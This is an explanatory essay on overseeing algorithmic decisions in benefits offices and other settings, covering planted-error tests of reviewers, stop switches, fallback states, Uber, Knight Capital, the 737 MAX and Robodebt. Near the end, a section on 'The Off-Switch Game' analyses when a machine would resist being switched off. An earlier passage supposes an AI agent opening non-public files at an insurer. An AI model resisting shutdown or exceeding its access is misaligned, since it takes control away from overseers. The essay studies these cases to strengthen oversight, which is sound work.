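Green wants to shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and show evidence that the planned oversight works. In 2022, none of the policies he surveyed required anyone to test the people and the algorithm together before the algorithm was put to use.

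The tests would begin in a laboratory with members of the public, who are cheap to recruit and can reveal obvious problems. The agency would then test the officials who will do the job. It would use the algorithm only if the results suggested that decisions would improve, and it would keep monitoring afterwards because behaviour can change over time. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the plan. One of Green's models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

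Some uses would be rejected before any test of the reviewers. Green, for example, supports outright bans on police face recognition because he thinks it would be unjust even if it were accurate and well supervised. Good test results for the reviewers wouldn't address that objection, and he worries that such results would make it harder to raise.

A weakness of his proposal for the remaining uses is that, when the evidence is missing, officials usually carry on deciding by themselves, and nobody has to show that they do this well. Green himself cites research in which algorithms made predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. Suppose that unaided officials at the benefits office wrongly suspend 400 claimants a month, and that the algorithm with a reviewer would wrongly suspend 140. If the office rejected the algorithm for lack of a test, 260 more people would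 lose their income every month.

The agency should therefore test the officials alone, the algorithm alone, and the two together on the same files. This answers the objection while keeping Green's demand for evidence. The agency can still reasonably hold the algorithm to a higher standard than the officials it would join, because software repeats its mistakes in every similar file.

### Two teams with the same override rate

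The figures from the benefits office show why the override rate, which many offices already record, can't be used to test whether reviewers catch the algorithm's errors. Green notes that some guidance also looks at how often reviewers agree with the algorithm, warning that a decision may count as solely automated if they agree too often.

Suppose one team of reviewers reads the files and overturns 60 per cent of the 350 wrong flags and 10 per cent of the 150 right ones:

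(0.60 × 350) + (0.10 × 150) = 210 + 15 = 225 overrides

If one team of reviewers overturns 225 of an algorithm's 500 flags, its override rate is 45 per cent. A second team could overturn 45 per cent of the flags at random, without opening a file, and also produce 225 overrides. The number of overrides alone therefore doesn't show whether reviewers are catching the algorithm's errors.

| Result in one month | Team that reads the files | Team that overrides at random |
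|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 225 (45%) | 225 (45%) |
| Honest claimants cleared | 210 | about 157 |
| Honest claimants suspended | 140 | about 193 |
| Fraudulent claimants cleared | 15 | about 68 |
| Share of overrides that were right | 93% | 70% |

The random team leaves 53 more honest claimants without income and lets more than four times as many frauds through. A manager who looked only at the override rate couldn't tell the teams apart. If she set a minimum rate of 45 per cent to prevent rubber-stamping, the random team would meet it.

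The manager learns less than it seems from checking a sample of the overrides. Seven in ten of the random team's overrides are right, but only because seven in ten of the algorithm's flags are wrong. The manager would also need to check a sample of the suspensions that reviewers upheld, because the harmed claimants are in that group.

A better measure is the share of wrong flags that reviewers overturn minus the share of right flags they overturn. The team that reads the files scores 60 − 10 = 50 points, and the random team scores 45 − 45 = 0. A team that approved every flag, or overturned every flag, would also score 0. The office can still decide that wrongful suspensions are worse than missed frauds, but it should do so after seeing both percentages.

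To calculate either percentage, the office has to know which flags were wrong. Appeals identify some of them but miss everyone who gives up. The office could fully investigate a random sample of flagged claims, which is expensive but gives a fair picture. Or it could add cases to the queue for which it already knows the answer.

### Planting errors

In a planted-error test, the office takes 50 closed files in which a full investigation cleared the claimant. It changes the names and dates, adds a flag and a typical score, and mixes the files into the normal queue. Reviewers know the office runs such tests but can't tell which files are planted. Nobody's income depends on the result. Someone needs to answer the phone as the claimant or the employer, or a reviewer who calls will discover the test.

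Suppose the reviewers catch 30 of the 50 false flags, or 60 per cent. With so few files, luck affects the result, and a 95 per cent confidence interval shows roughly by how much:

60% ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50) ≈ 60% ± 14 points

The true rate could plausibly be between 46 and 74 per cent, so an office that has promised to catch at least half the wrong flags can't yet be confident that it does. Testing four times as many files would halve the width of that range, to about 53 to 67 per cent.

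The lower end of the 50-file range is also barely above 45 per cent, which is what the random team would score on average. The office should therefore plant 50 files from proven frauds as well. The team that reads the files would clear about 5 of those and the random team about 22, so the teams would be easy to tell apart. Including frauds would also prevent a reviewer from getting a perfect score by cancelling every flag.

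Planted errors should be believable. In the mammography experiment that AuntMinnieEurope describes, researchers secretly shifted 30 per cent of the AI's recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but not absurd. The benefits office can use mistakes its algorithm has really made, in several kinds, as in this invented result:

| Reason the flag is wrong | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
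| The employer sent payroll records late | 10 | 9 |
| Someone misplaced a decimal point | 10 | 8 |
| The claimant moved house twice | 10 | 7 |
| The system merged two people with the same name | 10 | 4 |
| The address is blank because it is protected | 10 | 2 |

Ten files are too few to give an exact rate for each kind of mistake, but they would be enough to show a manager that reviewers don't understand protected addresses, which the total of 30 would not have shown.

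Planting too many files at once can distort the test, because people look harder when they keep finding mistakes. The old algorithm is wrong so often that 50 extra false flags would hardly stand out. The better algorithm described earlier produces 160 flags a month, only 10 of them wrong. Planting 50 more errors in one month would raise the share of wrong flags from 6 to 29 per cent, which might make reviewers much more alert than usual. The office could plant two a month and wait just over two years for a full result, or plant more and accept that it will probably overestimate how many errors its reviewers normally catch.

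Planted files can also test a remedy. The office could show half of them with the score visible from the start and the other half with the score hidden until the reviewer has recorded her own answer, choosing at random which files go in which group. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 60 to 75 per cent, it would need about 150 false flags in each group. That is a lot for one office, but several offices with the same software could share the work.

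### Signs that review is failing

Planted-error tests take time, so an office also needs warning signs it can check every week. No single sign proves that reviewers are missing errors, because each can have an innocent cause.

Falling reading time is the easiest sign to measure. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the average time per mammogram fell during the session, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher. But in the knee study, clinicians were faster and more accurate with the software, taking 9.4 seconds per scan instead of 14.0. If benefits reviewers become faster, the office should compare their scores on planted errors before and after. If they still catch as many, they are probably faster because they have learned the job.

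Uniform agreement means reviewers uphold nearly everything, or all override at almost the same rate. A reviewer who upholds 98 per cent of flags might be doing her job well with the better algorithm, but with the old one she must be approving hundreds of wrong flags. If five reviewers with different cases all override 45 per cent of flags month after month, the manager should ask whether someone has given them an unofficial target.

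The most informative sign is a lack of overrides in doubtful cases. The knee clinicians were nearly always right when the software's output was close to certain either way, but in part of the range in between, they did worse with the software than without it. A benefits office can look for a similar pattern by dividing its flags into the 250 with the highest scores and the 250 with the lowest. Suppose 140 of the high-scoring flags and 210 of the low-scoring flags are wrong.

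| Overrides | High-scoring flags | Low-scoring flags |
|---|---|---|
| Team that reads the files | 95 of 250 (38%) | 130 of 250 (52%) |
| Team that overrides at random | about 112 of 250 (45%) | about 112 of 250 (45%) |

This comparison separates the two teams even though the manager doesn't know which flags are wrong. It can't catch every careless reviewer, because one who read only the scores and cancelled mostly low-scoring flags would produce the same pattern as a careful reviewer. But if reviewers override few or none of the low-scoring flags, the manager should pull ten of those files that afternoon and read them herself.

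## Stopping the system and taking over from it

When an algorithm makes the same mistake in every file, reviewers can't keep up by correcting one decision at a time, so someone has to stop the whole system. Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state" (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of July 2026).

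Regaining control of a system takes four steps. Someone has to notice that something is wrong, and then someone has to stop the system. The system then has to enter a fallback state, which its designers chose so that stopping does the least harm. Finally, people have to carry on the work by hand until engineers repair the system.

Article 14 covers these steps unevenly. It requires that overseers be able to detect anomalies, but it doesn't define a safe state or require an office to keep staff who can work without the software. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) treat the Act's 2021 draft as an "anti-example". They argue that regulators often add a human in ways that make both the person and the machine likely to fail, and they would prefer to regulate the two as one system. The failures at Uber, Knight Capital and Boeing support this view, because in each case a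 company had badly prepared the people nominally in charge.

### Noticing the fault

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in March 2018 had a safety driver whose job was to notice trouble and take over. The NTSB's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash.

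| Seconds before impact | The car | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | The software predicts that this "vehicle" will continue along the next lane | Still looking down, though an attentive driver could now have seen the pedestrian |
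| 1.2 | The software registers an emergency but holds off braking and gives no warning | Still looking down |
| 1 | Still not braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, which the NTSB thought was probably enough to avoid the crash or soften the impact. This driver had about one second. She had been streaming a video for the whole trip and had looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving.

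Uber could have found this out from a camera in the car that pointed at the driver, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped sending a second employee in each car, who might have seen the pedestrian or told the driver to put her phone away.

The NTSB calls the Tempe driver's inattention a typical effect of automation complacency. Zerilli and colleagues also warn about this complacency in people who supervise reliable machines. The driver had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself.

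The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial plants, that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over something that hardly ever changes. The Tempe car had been on public roads for almost 39 minutes. But the driver had her video on from the start, so shorter shifts alone would not have solved the problem. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two employees in each car again. It also installed a camera system that alerts the driver and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

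In office work and on computer networks, a fault can go unnoticed for months. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out computer tasks by itself, opens non-public files at a public health insurer in June. The company that runs the agent learns of this in August and tells the government in September. A stop button would be no help in July, because the company wouldn't know there was anything to stop. Even after the company found out, the government wouldn't know to check its own systems until the company told it. An organisation therefore needs one deadline for detecting faults and another for telling the people affected.

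### What each day of delay costs

Calvert quotes Roff and Moyes, two writers on weapons, who require "a potential for timely intervention". How quickly someone must intervene depends on how fast the harm grows. In Tempe, someone had to act within seconds, but the benefits office can take days.

Suppose the office's flags suspend payments at once, and a fault raises their number from 500 to 2,500 a month, or about 83 a day. If the office notices after 21 days, the number of people affected is:

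2,500 ÷ 30 × 21 = 1,750

If it notices after two days, about 167 people are left without income. If the algorithm still catches its usual 150 frauds a month, 94 per cent of the people it flags are now honest. About 1,645 honest claimants therefore have no income in the first case, and 157 in the second.

The office can detect a fault this large by counting each day's flags. A normal day brings about 17. If the flags were independent, chance would rarely move that number by more than about eight, so 83 would stand out on the first day. In practice flags come in bunches, for example when employers send in payroll records, so the office should check its past figures before it sets an alarm. In this example, 40 a day might be a sensible threshold.

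Smaller faults take longer to find. If flags rise from 17 to 20 a day, no single day looks unusual. Over a month the total would be 600 instead of 500, which is very unlikely to happen by chance, but by then about 100 more people would have lost a payment.

Counting flags won't reveal a fault that changes whom the algorithm flags but not how many. To catch that, the office could run the same 20 closed claims through the software every morning, all from honest people the software has never flagged. If it flags six of them one morning, something has changed since the previous day's run.

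Unlike an alarm, an automatic limit works even when nobody is there to respond. If the software halts all suspensions once it reaches 40 in a day, the fault affects 40 people, and no one else loses money until a manager has looked into it.

### Finding what to switch off

On the morning of 1 August 2012, staff at Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, saw that something was badly wrong. The firm still lost over $460 million, largely because they didn't know what to switch off. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

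In the last days of July, Knight had installed new software on the servers that sent orders to the stock exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and Knight had reused the old program's activation signal for the new software. When the market opened, orders carrying that signal started the old program, which kept sending more orders without checking whether it had already filled the customer's order. It turned 212 customer orders into over four million trades in 45 minutes.

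Knight had missed warnings before the market opened. Its systems sent staff 97 e-mails that named the old program, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, senior staff watched a huge position build up in one account. The account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell which system was responsible. The system kept trading while they looked for the cause. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which started the old program on those servers too. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes.

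The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. A rule to disconnect first and look for the cause afterwards would have let them act without understanding the fault. People hesitate to disconnect because customers' orders then go unfilled or have to go elsewhere. This hesitation is a good reason to settle the rule before an emergency.

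Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not linked it to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, so the people watching it had to remember them. Yet the firm already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. It had also been warned in October 2011, when another of its systems lost nearly $7.5 million after trading on test data. Knight made changes to prevent that mistake but did not look for wider problems. It later paid $12 million to settle the case over the 2012 failure, according to the SEC (2013).

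The benefits office could also make the mistake of switching off only the fraud algorithm, which prevents new errors but doesn't stop the payment system from acting on earlier ones. If the manager turns off the algorithm on Tuesday, the payment system still has Monday's list of 83 flagged claimants and will stop their money on Friday.

A switch for stopping automated benefit cuts is better placed in the payment system, at the last point before a claimant loses money, because there it works whichever program has failed. Someone on every shift should have permission to use it without asking a superior. The office should test the switch on a quiet day with an invented claimant. If that claimant's payment still stops, the office has found the problem without hurting anyone. The order to stop must also reach the system, which is difficult with weapons whose signals an enemy can jam.

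### Choosing a fallback state

The benefits office can stop its software in two ways. It can freeze everything as it is, which leaves the people already flagged without money, or it can lift the suspensions made since the fault began and keep paying until an official has looked at each case. The second is the better fallback state here, because the fault suspends nearly 550 honest claimants a week, while running without the algorithm lets through about 35 fraudulent claims a week.

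Uber's car had a very weak fallback state. When the software detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it delayed braking for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. Uber relied on the driver to act during that second, but the car did not alert her when it began. If the software then calculated that it could no longer prevent a crash within its braking limit, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

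Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency brake, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, its brake avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations came from the manufacturer and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle research centre, recreated the crash on a test track with a dummy, and the standard Volvo also either stopped in time or slowed significantly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's brake on.

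United Nations Regulation 157, the rule for automated lane keeping, is designed for the possibility that the driver does not respond to a request to take over. It covers cars that steer, accelerate and brake by themselves on motorways and similar roads while the driver does something else. The rule took effect in January 2021 for speeds of up to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes.

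The car has to monitor whether the driver is available, for example by tracking her eye and head movements. If it doesn't find enough signs that she is available within 30 seconds, it warns her. If she ignores the warning for 15 seconds, or if the car is approaching a situation it can't handle, it keeps driving while it signals her to take over, and it makes the signal stronger within four seconds.

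If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car brings itself to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must normally wait ten seconds after the first signal before doing this, but it may start at once after a severe failure. It should brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve without waiting for her.

At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds and needs about another 160 metres to stop at that rate of braking. It must therefore be able to drive itself safely for about half a kilometre after it signals the driver to take over. The driver gets far more time than the two to four seconds available in Tempe, but someone who has been absorbed in a film may need much of it to understand the traffic around her. A stationary car in a motorway lane is also dangerous, so it may be safer for a car that can change lanes by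 itself to leave the lane before stopping.

The benefits office could copy this design. When the daily count reaches the alarm level, the software alerts the duty manager. If nobody responds within two hours, suspensions stop automatically and payments continue.

### Carrying on by hand

An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback state is usually a pilot flying by hand. Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after take-off. All 189 people on board died, according to *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, a notice from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau. A false sensor reading had triggered MCAS, an automatic system that pushed the nose down. The pilots brought the nose back up, and MCAS pushed it down again.

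According to Euronews (2019), Indonesian investigators found that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly when the automatic flight controls malfunctioned. The pilots could stop MCAS with two cockpit switches that cut power to the motor it used. On the aircraft's previous flight, another crew had faced the same fault, used those switches and landed safely. But Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual, and the crew of flight 610 never used the switches.

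Investigators blamed the Lion Air crash on the aircraft's design and maintenance as well as on training, so a better manual might not have been enough. HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* reports that they highlighted nine factors, and that the chief investigator said the accident might not have happened if any one of them had been absent.

In the second 737 MAX crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, the pilots stopped the automatic system by cutting power to the motor it used to adjust the tail. They then had to adjust the tail by hand, using a wheel in the cockpit, but they couldn't turn the wheel against the force of the air.

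Boeing's redesign relies less on the pilots. According to Boeing, MCAS now acts only if two sensors agree, and it activates only once in response to a false reading. Pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. These limits are part of the system itself, like the automatic cap on suspensions in the benefits office.

Bainbridge saw a more general problem with taking over by hand, which is that people lose skills they don't practise. A company automates a job because the machine does it better, then keeps a person to step in when the machine fails, but that person rarely gets to practise. Failures also tend to come in unusual situations, where the person would need more skill than an ordinary operator. Bainbridge added that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had first learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience.

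She was equally doubtful that a person could check a computer that does the job better than the person can. In a passage the EDPS quotes, she wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." That is too strong for a benefits office, where a reviewer can't repeat all the software's calculations but can phone an employer and find out that a payslip is wrong.

The office would have trouble replacing the software, however. Its four reviewers have a combined 480 hours a month, enough for 640 full checks at 45 minutes each. Checking all 10,000 claims would take 7,500 hours, or 63 reviewers. If the four picked 640 claims at random, they would find about 13 frauds, whereas the algorithm flags 150. The office could accept that for a few weeks. By the second month, a manager would be under pressure to switch the software back on whether or not anyone had repaired it. An older, simpler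 rule for choosing files, tested and kept ready, would make it easier to wait for a repair.

The reviewers would also be out of practice. Someone who has seen only flagged and scored files may not know what an ordinary claim looks like. The office could have them work without the software for one day a month. At six hours per reviewer, this would take 24 of the team's 105 spare hours and allow 32 full checks.

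Reviewers should practise taking over too. Elish cites an Air France crash as evidence that people do badly when they have to take over at the last minute in an emergency. A reviewer who takes over after a three-week fault has more time than a pilot, but she still needs to know which claims the software flagged, which letters have gone out and whose rent is due first. The office should make sure she can get this information while the software is switched off.

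### Whether a machine would let people stop it

None of these machines could decide whether to let people stop it, but a more capable one might. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-authors, examines when such a machine would have a reason not to disable its off switch. In the paper's model, the machine can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. Its goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are.

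Suppose the machine is considering an action that has an 80 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. If it acts without asking, the expected value is:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits, a human who never makes mistakes will allow the good action and block the bad one, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Now suppose that she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever kind of action it is. She then blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, so waiting is worth:

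0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e

Waiting for a reviewer is worth more than 4 only if the reviewer's error rate, e, is below one third. The benefits office's reviewer is wrong about one file in five, so waiting for her is worth 5.6.

The machine gains from waiting because it is uncertain how much the action is worth. If it were sure that the action was worth 10, waiting would be worth at most 10, so it would gain nothing by letting anyone interfere. Hadfield-Menell and co-authors therefore suggest that designers should leave machines uncertain about what people want.

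The result depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the machine's objective matches the human's. If designers rewarded a fraud algorithm for every suspension, each cancelled suspension would reduce its reward, and it would have no reason to wait for a reviewer. The calculation also assumes that the human is as likely to block a good action as to allow a bad one. Waiting is worth 4, the same as having no human at all, if she approves everything, and 0 if she blocks everything.

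Other assumptions change how reliable the human has to be.

| Change to the example | The machine gains by waiting only if the human is wrong less often than |
|---|---|
| None | 1 time in 3 |
| Being switched off costs 5 | 1 time in 5 |
| Waiting for an answer costs 2 | 1 time in 6 |
| The machine thinks that the chance of harm is 1 per cent, when it is really 20 | About 1 time in 50 |

If the fallback state is bad, switching the machine off is harmful, so even a machine that shares people's goals has less reason to allow it. The overconfident machine in the last row is more worrying because it underestimates the danger. People have more need to stop it, but by its own calculation it should wait only for someone who is almost never wrong. People should therefore put the off switch where the machine's calculations can't affect it. In the benefits office, that means letting the payment system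 ignore the algorithm's list.

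## Letting the harmed person challenge the decision

When a benefits office stops a payment by mistake, the claimant often notices the mistake before anyone at the office does, because she knows what she earned and when. If she can challenge the decision, staff can use what she knows, and she gains some control over a system that otherwise only its owners can correct.

The harmed person has to complete five steps: find out that an algorithm played a part in the decision, get the reasons, put their case, reach a human who can change the outcome, and have the harm undone. People drop out along the way. If four in five of those who reached each step completed it, only about one in three people would complete all five.

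### What the law offers at each step

| Step | UK Article 22C | GDPR Article 22(3) and related articles | AI Act Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being told that an algorithm decided | Information about the decision | Articles 13 to 15, not Article 22(3) | An explanation of the AI system's role, if she asks |
| Getting reasons | Not mentioned separately | Article 15, as the EU Court reads it | The main elements of the decision |
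| Putting her case | A right to make representations | A right to express her point of view | Nothing |
| Reaching a human | A right to human intervention | A right to human intervention | Nothing |
| Having the harm undone | A right to contest the decision | A right to contest the decision | Nothing |

The British and GDPR rights apply only to significant decisions made by software alone, and British police can sometimes withhold those rights. None of the three provisions requires an office to keep paying a claimant while it considers her challenge. British ministers could add that duty, because Article 22D in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lets them require further safeguards.

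Adding a competent reviewer can leave a claimant with fewer of these rights. Of the 350 honest claimants whom the office's algorithm flags each month, the team that reads the files clears 210 and wrongly suspends 140. Because a human took a meaningful part in those 140 decisions, neither Article 22C nor Article 22(3) covers them. Those wrongly suspended have to rely on whatever appeal the benefits legislation gives them.

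Article 86 can still help them. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it covers significant decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of most listed high-risk systems, if the person thinks the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even if an official made the decision. An opinion piece from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc argues that the article may have limited practical impact because the GDPR's right to an explanation overshadows it. That criticism is fair for decisions that software takes alone, but Article 86 may be the only one of the three provisions that applies to the 140. Its main weakness is that a claimant has to ask for an explanation, and she has no reason to ask if nobody has told her about the software.

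It is also unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) wrote that Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026, but this was before the EU postponed the high-risk rules. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed requirements, so a claimant could argue that the delay does not affect it.

### Reasons a person can use

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but withheld further details as a trade secret. The score it showed her suggested very good credit, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

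An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The city of Vienna then declined to enforce the ruling, although the agency had disclosed nothing more. The customer sued again, and a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, what the agency had to explain to her. The EU court answered in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

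The Court of Justice of the European Union found "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15 of the GDPR. It reasoned that people can't effectively contest an automated decision, or give their view of it, unless they understand the reasons for it. The organisation must therefore describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must also be able to understand how the data were used.

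Sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. An organisation can't excuse itself by saying its system is too complicated to explain. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different data.

If the benefits office sent a claimant a letter that gave only a fraud score of 0.83, she would have nothing specific to dispute. A better letter would state that payroll records show £1,400 for May, that she declared £900, and that the software would not have flagged a difference of under £100. She could then reply that her employer paid the other £500 in June.

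This kind of explanation is less helpful when the rule is bad. If the office flags everyone who has moved house twice in a year, she would learn from the letter that one move would have been fine. She couldn't undo a move, but she would know that the office suspects people for moving, and she could challenge the rule.

She may also doubt that the explanation is true. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that Dun & Bradstreet should disclose its formula, the value it gave the customer for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not give her a direct right to all of this. If an organisation believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how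 much she may see. National law can't set a general rule refusing access to trade secrets, as Austria's did.

This compromise protects the other people on the list, but it is slow. The Court answered more than five years after the first Austrian ruling in the customer's favour. Someone who has lost her income can't wait that long, so the office needs to give usable reasons in its first letter.

The judgment doesn't bind British courts, and the phrase "information about decisions" in Article 22C doesn't explicitly include the reasons. But the Court's argument works equally well in Britain, because a claimant can't make useful representations without knowing what she has to answer.

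### How Robodebt turned averages into debts

Reasons and a right of review are of little use if the claimant can't get the evidence she needs. Many people had this problem under Robodebt, the Australian scheme that sent debt notices to welfare recipients. A Royal Commission (a public inquiry) led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported on the scheme in July 2023. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), explains how the debts arose.

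Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office had figures from employers, but these often covered a whole year. If a recipient didn't explain a difference between the employer's figure and her declarations, the software divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights it covered.

Suppose a student works for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year at A$2,000 each. She then studies for 13 fortnights, earns nothing and claims benefit. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, so the average is:

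26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200 a fortnight (an invented rate), the software finds an overpayment of:

13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$5,200

A 10 per cent penalty, which the scheme could add automatically, brings the demand to A$5,720. The student owes nothing. Her declarations and her employer's figure were both correct, so an official who checked them for errors would have found none. The mistake was assuming that she earned the same amount all year. According to a report for the commission, which its author describes on Austaxpolicy, this assumption is particularly unlikely to hold for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

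Before Robodebt, differences between the two sets of figures only prompted a manual review. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, those with the strongest signs of overpayment. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required employers to supply more specific pay information. Robodebt was designed to remove most of this work. It initially targeted 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and by late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files officers had previously reviewed in a year.

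The recipients now had to do the checking by showing what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed and others were unhelpful. The department had the power to demand these documents itself, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out.

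The department had also deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters, so that people would have to respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact. Some letters went to old addresses, and some people who received one thought their dealings with the department were long over. Even people who cooperated could end up with a false debt, because the letter asked them to confirm their employer's annual figure, and when they truthfully did so, the software averaged it. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

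### Why winning appeals did not stop the scheme

Recipients could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, but they first had to work out what had happened, which was virtually impossible from the department's documents. Some managed it, and tribunal members cancelled a number of debts because averaging alone could not prove what anyone had earned.

According to the commission's overview in the Tasmanian Times, the department corrected those cases as the tribunal directed and otherwise ignored the decisions. It could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal, where a ruling might have settled the question for everyone. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients were unlikely to hear of them.

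The department's lawyers had less excuse for missing the problem. In 2014, in-house lawyers at the ministry responsible for benefits policy had warned that averaging might conflict with the legislation. In August 2018, outside solicitors wrote in draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but nobody finalised the draft or acted on it. When a recipient named Masterton went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as nil, hoping to end the case.

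An agency that wants to keep a faulty scheme running can do so by conceding to the few people who challenge its decisions and continuing to collect from the rest. Each concession ends a case that might have produced a binding ruling.

A second case, Amato, ended the practice. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that averages could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person's earnings had been steady. The government then settled the case, with a court declaration to the same effect, and announced on 19 November 2019 that it would no longer raise debts from tax data alone. Individual challenges stopped Robodebt, but this took more than three years from the launch of the online system and required a court declaration about the method as well as one person's debt.

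In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judgment on a later class action, the Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from some 381,000 of them. Williams, McEwan and Carter (2021), in *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient*, count the class more broadly, as some 648,000 people who had received automated notices, and report that the first settlement offered almost a third of them no payment.

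In 2020 the government agreed to repay what it had collected and cancel the rest. Compensation took much longer. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the first settlement distributed about A$112 million in 2022, and that the Federal Court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026. Some people can choose to have their losses assessed individually, but those payments are not expected to start until mid-2028, nearly twelve years after the online system began. No payment can undo the worst of the harm. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that two mothers whose sons died by suicide after receiving notices took part in the class actions.

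### What appeals do for the 140

The benefits office's mistakes are smaller, but the arithmetic is also discouraging. Suppose a quarter of the 140 wrongly suspended claimants appeal and 80 per cent of them win:

140 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 28

The office restores 28 payments, but 112 honest people still have no income. Seven of them appealed and lost, and 105 never appealed. If every appeal succeeded, the office would restore only seven more payments. Doubling the number of people who appeal would restore 28 more, assuming the success rate stayed at 80 per cent. A manager who saw only that rate might think the appeals were working well.

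The office could instead keep paying everyone until a second official confirms the suspension, after hearing from the claimant and without seeing the first reviewer's conclusion. The first reviewers upheld 275 flags, of which 140 were wrong and 135 were right. Suppose the second official also recognises 80 per cent of the honest claimants and her check takes a month.

| | Suspend first and allow appeals | Pay until a second official confirms |
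|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants who get or keep their money | 28 | 112 |
| Honest claimants left without it | 112 | 28 |
| Fraudulent claimants paid during the check | 0 | 135 |
| Cases that need a second look | 35, plus any appeals by fraudulent claimants | 275 |

The two results for honest claimants are exactly reversed because claimants no longer have to ask for the second look. The person who decides is equally accurate in both cases.

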